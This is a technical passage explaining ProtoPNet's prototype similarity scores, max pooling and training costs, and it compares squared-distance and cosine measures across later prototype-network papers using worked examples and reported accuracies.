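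Both matches are also much closer than two random points in the box would typically be. If $D$ is 128, the typical difference per channel is about 0.012 for the clay-colored head and 0.05 for the Brewer's head, compared with 0.41 for two random points. The scale of a similarity score depends on how training has arranged the features, and the score is not a percentage or a probability. A reader can compare scores within one network, but a score of 3.954 alone does not show how much two heads look alike to a person.

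The November 2018 version gave a slightly different formula, $\log\big(1 + 1/(d^2 + \varepsilon)\big)$, which equals $\log\big((d^2 + 1 + \varepsilon)/(d^2 + \varepsilon)\big)$. The extra $\varepsilon$ in the numerator changes the similarity by at most about 0.0001, so the two formulas are interchangeable in practice. That version also reported different scores in the corresponding example, 1.993 for the clay-colored sparrow's head and 0.697 for the head of a field sparrow, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.16 and 0.99. The change in formula is too small to explain the different scores, so they must come from differences in the trained networks.

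### Activation maps and max pooling

Applying the formula at every position gives each prototype an activation map, with the same layout as the feature map. The map for $p_1$ is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3.927 | 0.871 |
| Bottom | 1.880 | 1.098 |

Each number in the activation map belongs to the latent patch at the same position. Enlarging the map to the size of the image gives a heat map that shows where a match occurred. Chen and colleagues distinguish these maps from class activation maps, an older technique that highlights the regions supporting a class. Each activation map in ProtoPNet belongs to one prototype, so it comes with a particular stored example, and its values come from distances rather than from weighted inner products.

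Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each map. For prototype $p_j$ the similarity score is

$$s_j = \max_{z} \; \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|_2^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|_2^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $z$ runs over all latent patches of the image. The similarity always falls as the distance grows, so the largest similarity is always at the smallest distance. The network can therefore find the minimum distance first and take one logarithm per prototype, 2,000 for a bird photograph instead of 98,000. The small example gives:

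| Prototype | Closest latent patch | Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ (A) | top left | 0.02 | 3.927 |
| $p_2$ (A) | top right | 0.04 | 3.256 |
| $p_3$ (B) | bottom left | 0.08 | 2.601 |
| $p_4$ (B) | bottom left | 0.32 | 1.417 |

Taking the maximum suits a part that may appear anywhere in the image and usually appears once. Standard ResNet and DenseNet classifiers average over all positions instead. If a sparrow's head scored 3.954 at one position and the other 48 positions scored 0.1 each, the average would be only 0.18. The maximum stays at 3.954 wherever the head is, and the network doesn't need to be given the head's location.

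Taking the maximum also discards information, including position. Shuffling the four patches of the example would leave all four scores unchanged, so the last layer cannot detect whether a head is above a breast or a wing is attached to a body. Some of this information may survive in the features, because the vector at each position also depends on the surrounding pixels.

Max pooling also discards the number of matches. If the bottom-right patch were a second copy of (0.9, 0.1), the score for $p_1$ would still be 3.927. Similarly, a second sparrow in a photograph doesn't raise the score for a head prototype if its head matches no better than the first. This is probably an advantage for identifying species, but it would be a drawback in a task where the number of matching regions matters, such as counting lesions.

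Several prototypes can also take their scores from the same patch. Both class B prototypes match the bottom-left patch best, so their two scores reflect one region of the image. In the bird network, ten high scores for a species might come from ten parts of the bird or from the same small area.

ProtoPNet takes the maximum similarity over the whole image, so the best match may not be on the bird. Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a downy woodpecker whose green background matches background prototypes from a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. They note that a green background is some evidence, because it suggests a woodland bird and makes a seabird less likely. But many species live in woods, and they acknowledge that such matches can lead to mistakes. The activation map shows when this happens, because it highlights leaves rather than the bird.

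### From scores to logits

The last layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each class:

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj}\, s_j .$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight from prototype $j$ to class $k$, and $m$ is the number of prototypes. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the layer has 400,000 weights, of which 2,000 are own-class and 398,000 are off-class. The layer has no bias, a constant that many linear layers add to each class regardless of the input. Each logit therefore depends only on comparisons with prototypes, and no species gets a fixed advantage for being common in the training set.

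In the small example, the logit for class A is

$$v_A = 3.927\,w_{A1} + 3.256\,w_{A2} + 2.601\,w_{A3} + 1.417\,w_{A4}.$$

In the simplest case, every own-class weight is 1 and every off-class weight is 0. The logits are then 7.18 for class A and 4.02 for class B, and softmax gives class A, the correct one, a probability of about 0.96. Neither of class B's prototypes matches as well as those of class A, but class B still gets a sizeable logit, partly because the example has only two channels. No squared distance inside the box can therefore exceed 2, and no similarity can fall below 0.405, whereas in a network with 128 channels a poor match can score close to zero.

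## Squared distance or cosine similarity

ProtoPNet's squared distance depends on both the length and the direction of a latent patch. Cosine similarity, the main alternative, depends only on direction. It is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two vectors, which equals their inner product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{z \cdot p}{\|z\|_2\,\|p\|_2}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

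The two measures can rank patches differently. In the small example, the prototype $p_4 = (0.9, 0.9)$ compares with two of the patches as follows:

| Latent patch | Squared distance to $p_4$ | Cosine with $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top right (0.2, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.857 |
| Bottom right (0.1, 0.1) | 1.28 | 1.000 |

The top-right patch is closer by squared distance. By cosine, the bottom-right patch is a perfect match, because it points in exactly the same direction as $p_4$. The squared distance splits into a part for length and a part for direction:

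$$\|z - p\|_2^2 = \big(\|z\|_2 - \|p\|_2\big)^2 + 2\,\|z\|_2\|p\|_2\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

For the bottom-right patch, the whole 1.28 comes from the difference in length. For the top-right patch, 0.20 comes from length and 0.30 from direction.

The better measure depends on what a vector's length means. A longer vector usually means that the network's features respond more strongly at that position. Cosine similarity ignores length, which would help if a sparrow's head in shadow produced the same pattern of features at half the strength. But then a position with almost no response, such as (0.1, 0.1), can count as a perfect match.

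Switching to cosine similarity would change the small example's prediction to class B. The highest cosine similarities are 0.991 and 0.997 for class A's prototypes and 1 for both of class B's. With own-class weights of 1 and off-class weights of 0, the logits are 1.988 for class A and 2.000 for class B. Training with cosine similarity would produce different features, so this result isn't evidence against it, but a network does need retraining when the measure changes.

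### Unit vectors and the range of the scores

If every patch and prototype is first rescaled to length 1, the disagreement disappears:

$$\|z - p\|_2^2 = 1 - 2\cos\theta + 1 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

The patch with the largest cosine is then also the patch at the smallest distance. Only the curve that turns this value into a score still differs:

| Cosine | Squared distance | ProtoPNet's log similarity |
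|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.210 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.927 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.791 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.405 |

Improving a match from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.01 to a cosine score but 5.28 to the log similarity.

In few-shot learning, Snell and colleagues found that squared distance worked much better than cosine similarity, and conjectured that cosine lacked a mathematical property their method relied on. *TADAM* (2018) found a simpler explanation in the cosine's narrow range. With five classes, a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other four gives the correct class a softmax probability of only 0.65. Multiplying the cosines by a scale factor raised accuracy from 54.5% to 68.2% on a standard five-class test, about the same as with squared distance. This problem affects ProtoPNet less, because it adds up the scores of ten prototypes for each class and its last layer can enlarge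 them.

### Earlier networks based on angles

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced TesNet, an early move away from distance, in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*. They objected that squared distance implicitly assumes that the patches around a prototype follow a Gaussian distribution, which real features may not. TesNet's prototypes have length 1, and a loss term pushes those of the same class towards right angles with each other, so that they represent different things. Its cluster and separation terms use cosines. The similarity score, however, is the inner product of a prototype with an unscaled patch, so the patch's length still affects the score. One score in the paper's network diagram is 15.311, far above a cosine's maximum of 1.

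*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) uses prototypes with several parts that can shift position to follow a bird's pose. It fixes the lengths of both the image features and the prototypes, so the squared distance between them depends only on their cosine similarity. Some ReLU features are zero in every channel and have no direction, so the network adds a channel with the constant value 0.00001 before rescaling. During training, it also subtracts 0.1 radians from the angles between an image and the prototypes of other classes. This makes the wrong classes look more similar to the image than they are, so the network has to learn to separate them further.

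With a ResNet-50 backbone and uncropped bird photographs, this network reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for a ProtoPNet that Donnelly and colleagues retrained. It also reached 86.4% with its parts fixed in place, so their movement doesn't explain the gain. The adjustment to the angles and the term for right angles explain little of it either, since the network reached 86.1% without both. Cosine similarity is a likely cause, but the two networks also differed in the size of their prototypes.

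### Swapping only the measure

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, investigated whether newer prototype networks were better designed or just better tuned. Their software, ProtoPNeXt, let them change one component at a time. For each version they ran a Bayesian hyperparameter search, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Every search had the same computing time, three days on four graphics processors.

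Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than squared distance on all six backbones. On each one, even the first settings the search tried with cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than the best it found with squared distance. Allowing the prototypes to deform made little further difference. Willard and colleagues also ran searches that optimized for both accuracy and a prototype score. The score averages how few prototypes the network has, how consistently each one matches the same body part, and how little its matches move when noise is added to the image. On ResNet-50, optimizing for both raised the score from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 and lowered accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.2%. The resulting network had 253 prototypes for 200 species.

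The same group's later paper, by Moffett and colleagues, extends the comparison to five architectures. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* gives these accuracies on CUB-200-2011, for squared distance and then cosine, with each model chosen by its accuracy on separate validation images:

| | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2 → 78.6 | 84.5 → 86.5 | 69.2 → 73.4 |
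| TesNet | 74.0 → 77.4 | 86.3 → 86.2 | 66.0 → 72.5 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.5 → 78.1 | 82.8 → 86.5 | 64.8 → 74.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 50.0 → 76.9 | 76.3 → 86.1 | 46.5 → 73.4 |
| ProtoTree | 40.5 → 64.2 | 73.6 → 82.5 | 12.4 → 57.0 |

ST-ProtoPNet adds a second set of prototypes near the boundaries between classes, and ProtoTree replaces the last layer with a decision tree. Cosine similarity performed better than squared distance in every case except TesNet on ResNet-50, where the two performed equally well. ResNet-50 does best throughout, partly because it was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while the other backbones were pretrained on ImageNet.

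With cosine similarity instead of squared distance, ProtoPNet also ended up with far fewer distinct prototypes, mainly because projection often moves several prototypes onto the same training patch. The number fell from 1,983 to 1,062 on DenseNet-161, from 1,682 to 829 on ResNet-50 and from 2,134 to 809 on VGG-19. Among the most accurate ProtoPNets, 29% to 39% of the initial prototypes remained distinct with cosine, compared with 63% to 82% with squared distance. A shorter list of prototypes is easier to read, but cosine does not always shorten it. Deformable ProtoPNet on DenseNet-161 went from 1,744 prototypes to 7,764. In a user study, people judged the matches from cosine models to be more alike, by a ratio of 3 to 2.

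### Why rescaling helps

Moffett and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with a third measure to separate the effect of vector length from the effect of the curve. The measure rescales both vectors to length 1 and then applies the original log formula to their squared distance, so it ranks patches exactly as cosine does.

| | Squared distance | Rescaled distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
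| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 69.2 | 67.3 | 73.4 |
| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 81.5 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

Rescaling recovers most of the gain in four of the six cases. It recovers little on dogs with ResNet-50, but the gain there was only 1.2 points. The main exception is VGG-19 on birds, where rescaling did slightly worse than the original distance. Since the ranking of patches is the same, the remaining gap of 6.1 points must come from the curve, from its effect on training, or from luck in the search.

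Moffett and colleagues examined how the features cluster to explain the results. Just before the first projection, they divided the images' similarity to prototypes of their own class by their similarity to prototypes of other classes. A ratio above 1 means that an image's own class is closer. The ratio stayed close to 1 with cosine and was often between 0.5 and 0.7 with squared distance. Cosine had the better ratio in 34 of 36 comparisons, and on VGG-19 its ratio was better than the rescaled distance's at every setting they tried, which matches the accuracies.

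This comparison is weaker than it looks because the ratio depends on the shape of the similarity function. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, and an image has a cosine of 0.95 with its own class's nearest prototype and 0.99 with another class's. The ratio of the cosines is 0.96, but the ratio of the log similarities is 2.397/3.927 = 0.61. A ratio near 1 may therefore reflect the cosine function being flatter rather than better clusters. Moffett and colleagues recognise that the measures have different scales and tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of channels to allow for this, but that does not remove the problem. Comparing the original and rescaled distances is fairer because both use the log formula, and rescaling did improve the ratio.

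They also found that squared distance makes the channels more correlated, so a few directions in the feature space hold most of the useful information. Keeping only the strongest directions reduces these models' accuracy only slightly, while cosine models keep improving as more directions are added. The rescaled distance generally falls in between, but on VGG-19 it behaves like the original distance. This pattern of correlation matches the models' accuracies better than the clustering does, although it doesn't show which causes which.

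### The effect of shorter training

A fixed computing budget favours a measure that lets the network learn quickly. Moffett and colleagues distort training images as they load them, whereas the original ProtoPNet trained on a much larger stored set of distorted copies, so one of their epochs is effectively a tenth as long as an original one. They acknowledge that the longer original training probably helped squared distance reach reasonable accuracy. Their search could lengthen the schedule, but longer runs used more of the budget.

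Donnelly and colleagues' retrained ProtoPNets offer a check, since they also used squared distance and uncropped photographs:

| | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, Moffett and colleagues | 69.2 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Squared distance, Donnelly and colleagues | 75.4 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| Cosine, Moffett and colleagues | 78.6 | 86.5 | 73.4 |

The gains from cosine similarity are 3.2, 2.0 and 0.8 points, rather than 9.4, 2.0 and 4.2, when compared with the better of the two squared-distance results. These figures may slightly understate the gains, because Moffett and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images for validation. ProtoTree gains little from cosine similarity. The search found an accuracy of 82.5% with it on ResNet-50, and Donnelly and colleagues cite a published accuracy of 82.2% with squared distance.

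A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested the effect of the schedule directly. Li, Rudolf and colleagues, in *HyperPG*, trained four kinds of prototype on the bird photographs, once with ProtoPNet's full procedure and once with a single optimizer at a constant learning rate. The accuracies are averages of three runs:

| | ResNet-50, full | ResNet-50, simplified | DenseNet-121, full | DenseNet-121, simplified |
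|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 73.9 | 61.4 | 76.4 | 57.8 |
| Cosine | 78.5 | 71.7 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| Gaussian | 6.4 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 45.9 |
| HyperPG | 77.8 | 74.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |

Cosine similarity outperforms squared distance by 4.6 and 4.0 points with the full training procedure, and by 10.3 and 10.9 points with the simplified one. Under simplified training, cosine models converged within 20 epochs, while squared-distance models needed more than 200. Cosine similarity seems to add a few points when training is adequate for both measures, and much more when training is short or poorly tuned. The larger gain may matter more to someone with a new dataset and a limited budget.

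The squared-distance figures also call for some caution because they changed sharply between versions of the Karlsruhe work. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024), an earlier version, reported only 36.2% for squared distance on a dataset of car models, compared with 79.6% for cosine. The later version reports 75.4% for squared distance and the same 79.6% for cosine. The earlier version also found that squared distance got worse as the number of prototypes grew, while cosine did not, but this result may depend on the same weak squared-distance baseline.

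### Prototypes with a spread

The other two kinds of prototype in the Karlsruhe comparison describe a region rather than a point. A Gaussian prototype has a centre and a learned spread in each direction, so it can tolerate variation in some features and not in others. Its similarity score is the probability density at the patch. But densities take extreme values when there are many dimensions. With 128 channels and a spread of 1 in each, the density at the centre is about $10^{-51}$. These values may have contributed to the collapse to 6.4% on ResNet-50, which Li, Rudolf and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to the training settings.

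HyperPG applies a Gaussian to the cosine instead. Each prototype has an anchor direction, a mean cosine $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. With $\mu = 1$ it responds most to patches that point along the anchor, much like an ordinary cosine prototype. With $\mu = 0.5$ it responds most to patches at 60° from the anchor, which form a ring around it. The HyperPG paper presents this flexibility as an advantage, and HyperPG has the best accuracy under simplified training. But the flexibility makes "this looks like that" harder to justify. Two patches on opposite sides of the ring are 120° apart, yet both get the maximum score, so seeing a training patch from one side doesn't tell you much about what else the prototype matches.

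The measures differed most with a vision transformer, a network that uses attention instead of convolutions to combine information across an image. Under simplified training, cosine reached 69.2% and HyperPG 72.9%, while squared distance reached 23.4% and Gaussian prototypes 4.2%. Li, Rudolf and colleagues suggest that attention produces features that already lie close to a sphere, and conclude that only measures based on angles are viable with such backbones. However, they did not try the full training procedure on the transformer, and they list ProtoPFormer, an earlier prototype network built for transformers, as using Euclidean distance.

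## Stage one: learning features and prototypes by gradient descent

ProtoPNet first learns its features and prototypes by gradient descent, then replaces each prototype with a latent patch from a training photograph, and finally fits its last layer. During the first stage, the last layer's weights are fixed and everything before that layer can change.

### The cluster and separation costs

In this stage Chen and colleagues minimise

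$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

Cross-entropy alone would accept any features that tell the species apart. The cluster cost (Clst) and the separation cost (Sep) ask for a particular arrangement, in which the patches that matter for identification gather around prototypes of their own class. For $n$ training images, where image $x_i$ has class $y_i$,

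$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z}\; \|z - p_j\|_2^2, \qquad
\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z}\; \|z - p_j\|_2^2 .$$

$P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes assigned to the image's class, and $z$ runs over the image's latent patches. The cluster cost is low when every image has at least one patch close to at least one prototype of its class. The separation cost has a minus sign, so lowering it moves each image's patches away from the nearest prototype of any other class. In the small example, the closest class A prototype is $p_1$, at a squared distance of 0.02, and the closest class B prototype is $p_3$, at 0.08. The image's cluster cost is therefore 0.02 and its separation cost is −0.08.

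The cluster and separation costs both use minimum distances, and the gradient of a minimum depends only on the pair that attains it. Each image therefore affects only one prototype through each cost. In the bird network, an image's 49 patches form 490 pairs with the ten prototypes of its own species and 97,510 pairs with the other 1,990 prototypes. The cluster cost acts on the closest of the 490 pairs. Its gradient is $2(p - z)$ for the prototype and $2(z - p)$ for the patch, so gradient descent moves the two towards each other. The separation cost has the opposite sign, so it moves the closest of the 97,510 pairs apart. The other pairs receive no gradient from these two terms.

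With $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, the cluster cost would move $p_1$ from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.82, 0.18), towards the top-left patch at (0.9, 0.1). The separation cost would move $p_3$ from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.704, 0.704), away from the bottom-left patch at (0.5, 0.5). Prototypes $p_2$ and $p_4$ would not move. Patches are outputs of the network, so they cannot move as freely as prototypes. Their gradients pass back into the add-on layers and the backbone, which use the same weights at every position of every image, so a change that improves one patch also shifts others.

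Cross-entropy gives all 2,000 prototypes a gradient, because every similarity score enters the logits. Each prototype's gradient comes through the one patch that max pooling selected.

### The fixed last layer

Throughout this stage, each prototype's weight is fixed at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Chen and colleagues explain that the negative weights make the network learn features that keep image patches away from other classes' prototypes. For example, if a patch of a sparrow photograph comes too close to a wren prototype, the match lowers the sparrow's logit and raises the cross-entropy. Fixing the weights also ties each prototype to its assigned class, which rules out cases like the autoencoder classifier's ambiguous 2.

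In the small example, the two class A scores add up to 7.183 and the two class B scores to 4.018. The logits are

$$v_A = 7.183 - 0.5 \times 4.018 = 5.174, \qquad v_B = 4.018 - 0.5 \times 7.183 = 0.426,$$

and softmax gives class A a probability of 0.991.

The negative weights do less than this explanation suggests. The following derivation is not in the ProtoPNet paper, but it needs only the definition of the logits. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the similarity scores of class $k$'s own prototypes and $T$ the sum over all prototypes. Then

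$$v_k = S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T .$$

The term $0.5\,T$ is the same for every class, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Weights of 1.5 and 0 would therefore give the same probabilities and gradients. In the example, the logits would be 10.775 and 6.027 instead of 5.174 and 0.426, with a difference of 4.748 in both cases.

A sparrow patch near a wren prototype raises the cross-entropy even without negative weights, because the match raises the wren's logit and so lowers the sparrow's softmax probability. Setting the off-class weights to −0.5 instead of 0 is equivalent to multiplying the scores by 1.5, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With weights of 1 and 0, class A's probability was about 0.96. The equivalence to scaling holds only while all the off-class weights are equal, so it ends when they can change separately in the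 third stage.

It also gives a simple formula for the pull of cross-entropy on each prototype. If $\pi_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a similarity score is $1.5(\pi_k - 1)$ when $k$ is the prototype's class and the true one, and $1.5\,\pi_k$ when $k$ is a wrong one. Multiplying by the slope of the log similarity gives the derivative with respect to squared distance. For the small example, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the loss has these derivatives with respect to each prototype's smallest squared distance:

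| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Cross-entropy | Cluster cost | Separation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ (A) | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 | 1.63 |
| $p_2$ (A) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| $p_3$ (B) | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| $p_4$ (B) | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |

Gradient descent shortens the distance when the number is positive and lengthens it when the number is negative. The prototype that already matches best gets the strongest pull. $p_2$ doesn't necessarily move five times more slowly, because Adam, the version of gradient descent that Chen and colleagues use, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. On this image, only cross-entropy affects where $p_2$ moves.

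### Starting values, warm-up and learning rates

Each number in a prototype is initially drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With 128 channels, random points are usually so far apart that the log similarity is almost flat, with a slope of about −0.002. Cross-entropy can then pull on an own-class prototype with a strength of only about 0.003, compared with 1 for the cluster cost. Early in training, the cluster cost must therefore be mostly responsible for bringing prototypes near real features, with cross-entropy gaining influence as the distances shrink.

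The November 2018 version of the paper gives this schedule for the birds:

| Step | Epochs | Learning rate, backbone | Learning rate, add-on layers and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 5 | frozen | 0.003 |
| Joint training | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Last epoch | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

The usual reason for such a warm-up is that the new layers and prototypes start out random, so their first gradients would damage the pretrained features. Even after the warm-up, the backbone's learning rate is thirty times lower than that of the new parts. Each of the eleven epochs covers about 1,200 images per species, up from about 30 before random rotations, shears, distortions and flips enlarged the training set.

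The cluster coefficient $\lambda_1$ was 1. The separation coefficient $\lambda_2$ was 0.1 for images of 224×224 pixels and 0.25 for cropped images of 336×336. A small $\lambda_2$ seems sensible because the separation cost keeps falling as distances grow, whereas the cluster cost cannot fall below zero. A weight decay of 0.001 kept the convolutional weights small.

These settings vary by dataset. For mammograms, the same version of the paper uses 0.001 for both coefficients, learning rates ten times lower and no warm-up.

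Chen and colleagues judge the resulting feature space mainly by examples. The training and test patches nearest to one prototype are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another are all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Mismatches are often understandable. For example, one of the prototypes nearest to a cardinal is the red body of a summer tanager. In a two-dimensional map of test patches from five species, the patches cluster around their own species' prototypes. But the map includes only the patch from each image that is closest to a prototype of the image's own class, which makes tidy clusters more likely.

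### How many prototypes per class

Chen and colleagues give every class the same number of prototypes, so that no class goes without. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS (2019) asked what happens when that number changes. Accuracy was 72.4% with five prototypes per species, 76.1% with ten and 76.2% with fifteen. Going from ten to fifteen adds 1,000 prototypes for a gain smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so ten is a reasonable choice. The test probably used VGG-16 on cropped photographs, because the accuracy with ten prototypes equals the published figure for that setting.

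The plateau may not hold in other settings. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), by Wang, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TesNet), reports results on uncropped photographs for ProtoPNets with 10 and with 40 prototypes per species, the latter making 8,000 prototypes in all. Accuracy was 1.6 to 3.7 points higher with 40 than with 10 on all seven backbones. The ten-prototype figures match those of Donnelly and colleagues on the backbones reported above, so the two sets of models may have been trained differently, which could explain some of the gain.

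### Prototypes on the background

The objective does not require a matching patch to lie on the bird. If most photographs of an albatross show the sea, a sea prototype can satisfy the cluster cost as well as a head prototype. The separation cost penalizes the sea prototype only when photographs of other species contain the same background, and even then it pushes away just one prototype per image. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes are usually background, and they later prune prototypes on this basis.

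Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the two costs. The cluster cost keeps a prototype among the patches of its class, while the separation cost pushes it as far as possible from the boundary with other classes. The patterns farthest from the boundary are the easiest to classify, and Wang and colleagues call prototypes that capture them trivial. For two similar albatross species, such a prototype may show the water. In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, a tiny ProtoPNet placed its prototypes well away from the gap between the crescents.

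The remedy comes from the support vector machine, a classifier whose decisions depend on the support vectors, the training points nearest to the boundary. Wang and colleagues' network, ST-ProtoPNet, learns "support" prototypes near the boundary alongside trivial ones. Its two branches share a backbone, but each has its own add-on layers, prototypes and last layer, and the network sums their logits. Both branches use cluster and separation terms based on similarity rather than squared distance, as well as TesNet's term, which pushes prototypes of the same class toward right angles with each other.

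The branches differ in a term that compares the prototypes of different classes. For the support branch it is the closeness loss,

$$\ell_{\text{close}} = \sum_{c < c'}\; \min_{p \in P_c,\; q \in P_{c'}} p^{\top} q ,$$

where the prototypes have length 1. Training makes this sum as large as possible, so for each of the 19,900 pairs of species it pulls the two least similar prototypes together. The trivial branch has a discrimination loss with a maximum in place of the minimum. Training makes that one small, which pushes the two most similar prototypes apart. The support branch also gives its separation term a coefficient of 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the trivial branch. The network must therefore keep a sparrow's features away from the prototypes of a similar sparrow while those prototypes move closer, and this should force it to learn finer distinctions.

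The closeness loss brings the prototypes together, though not very close. With VGG-19, the average cosine between prototypes of different species was 0.27 in the support branch, an angle of about 74°, and almost zero in the trivial branch, an angle of about 90°.

On cropped birds, ST-ProtoPNet reached 82.9% to 86.1% accuracy across six backbones, compared with 77.2% to 80.8% for ProtoPNet. The new terms account for only part of this gain. On uncropped birds with ResNet-50, a version with neither term reached 86.5%, compared with 87.2% with the discrimination term, 87.5% with the closeness term and 88.0% with both branches. In Moffett and colleagues' comparison, however, the cosine versions of ProtoPNet and ST-ProtoPNet were about equally accurate.

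Wang and colleagues used outlines of the birds to measure how much of the prototypes' activation falls on the background. These results are for VGG-19 on uncropped photographs:

| | Share of activation on the bird (%) | Mean activation outside the bird relative to inside (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| TesNet | 59.4 | 39.0 |
| Trivial prototypes only | 63.1 | 34.5 |
| Support prototypes only | 63.9 | 28.7 |
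| ST-ProtoPNet | 66.4 | 28.1 |

Less than half of ProtoPNet's activation falls on the bird. Trivial prototypes alone produce most of the improvement in the first column, so it has little to do with the boundary. The second column supports the argument better because the large drop comes with the support prototypes. Both measures average the activation maps of a class's prototypes, so they do not show how many prototypes are on the background.

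A prototype near the boundary shows a head that could almost belong to another species. It helps explain a close decision but is a poor picture of what its own species typically looks like.

### Several prototypes on one part

The objective also has no term that makes the ten prototypes of a species differ from one another. Each similarity score adds to the logit separately, so the position that helps one prototype most is just as good for the other nine. The cluster cost needs only one close match per image, and if every photograph shows the head, a single head prototype can provide that match. Projection can then turn near-duplicates into exact duplicates.

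Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measured how often this happens. Their Distinctiveness score draws a box of fixed size around the place where each prototype of the correct class responds most strongly. It then computes the overlap of every pair of boxes, as the shared area divided by the combined area, and subtracts the average from 1. They trained each network on CUB-200-2011 with five prototypes per species and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels:

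| | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| TesNet | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| ProtoPool | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5 | 90.8 |

ProtoPNet's boxes overlapped by 88% on average, so its five prototypes mostly marked the same place. Accuracy was still 88.2%, which suggests that redundancy harms the explanation much more than the classification. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary ProtoPNets, because squared distance seems to work poorly with transformers. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, ProtoPNet's strongest responses were mostly outside the bird. The score can also change a lot with the setting. TesNet's was only 41.2% with three prototypes per species.

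Zhu and colleagues find prototypes by clustering instead of gradient descent. A frozen backbone turns a batch of images into patches, and a separate module discards the background. Within each class, the method then assigns each remaining patch to one prototype to maximise total similarity, while giving every prototype about the same number of patches. With 100 patches and five prototypes, each gets about 20, so the prototypes cannot all represent the head. The iterative Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm quickly finds an approximate solution. Each prototype then shifts slightly towards the mean of its patches.

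The prototypes are fixed after one epoch of this procedure. Five more epochs then adapt the features to the prototypes by training only a newly inserted transformer block and the prototypes' weights. An extra loss term pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of the same class.

The equal shares are essential, since accuracy fell from 91.0% to 9.3% without the assignment constraints. Without background removal, it fell to 64.3%. Clustering alone, without adapting the backbone, gave 78.0%. Leaving out the extra loss term barely changed accuracy (90.8%) but lowered Distinctiveness from 96.7% to 80.4%.

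Assigning each prototype an equal share of the patches is crude for birds, since a wing covers many more patches than an eye. The method may split the wing between two prototypes or merge the eye with the area around it. Its prototypes are also averages, and the user sees the training patches closest to them.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the redundancy to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards their mean late in training with cross-entropy. If all the patches of a species end up at one point, its prototypes end up there too. The paper calls this outcome inevitable and argues that penalties in the loss cannot prevent it, because cross-entropy eventually outweighs them.

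That claim is too strong, since TesNet uses such a penalty and its prototypes scored 81.9% for Distinctiveness in Zhu and colleagues' test. ProtoPNet's logits also depend only on each prototype's best match, so cross-entropy does not directly push the other patches of an image to collapse. Jia and colleagues tested their remedy but not this diagnosis.

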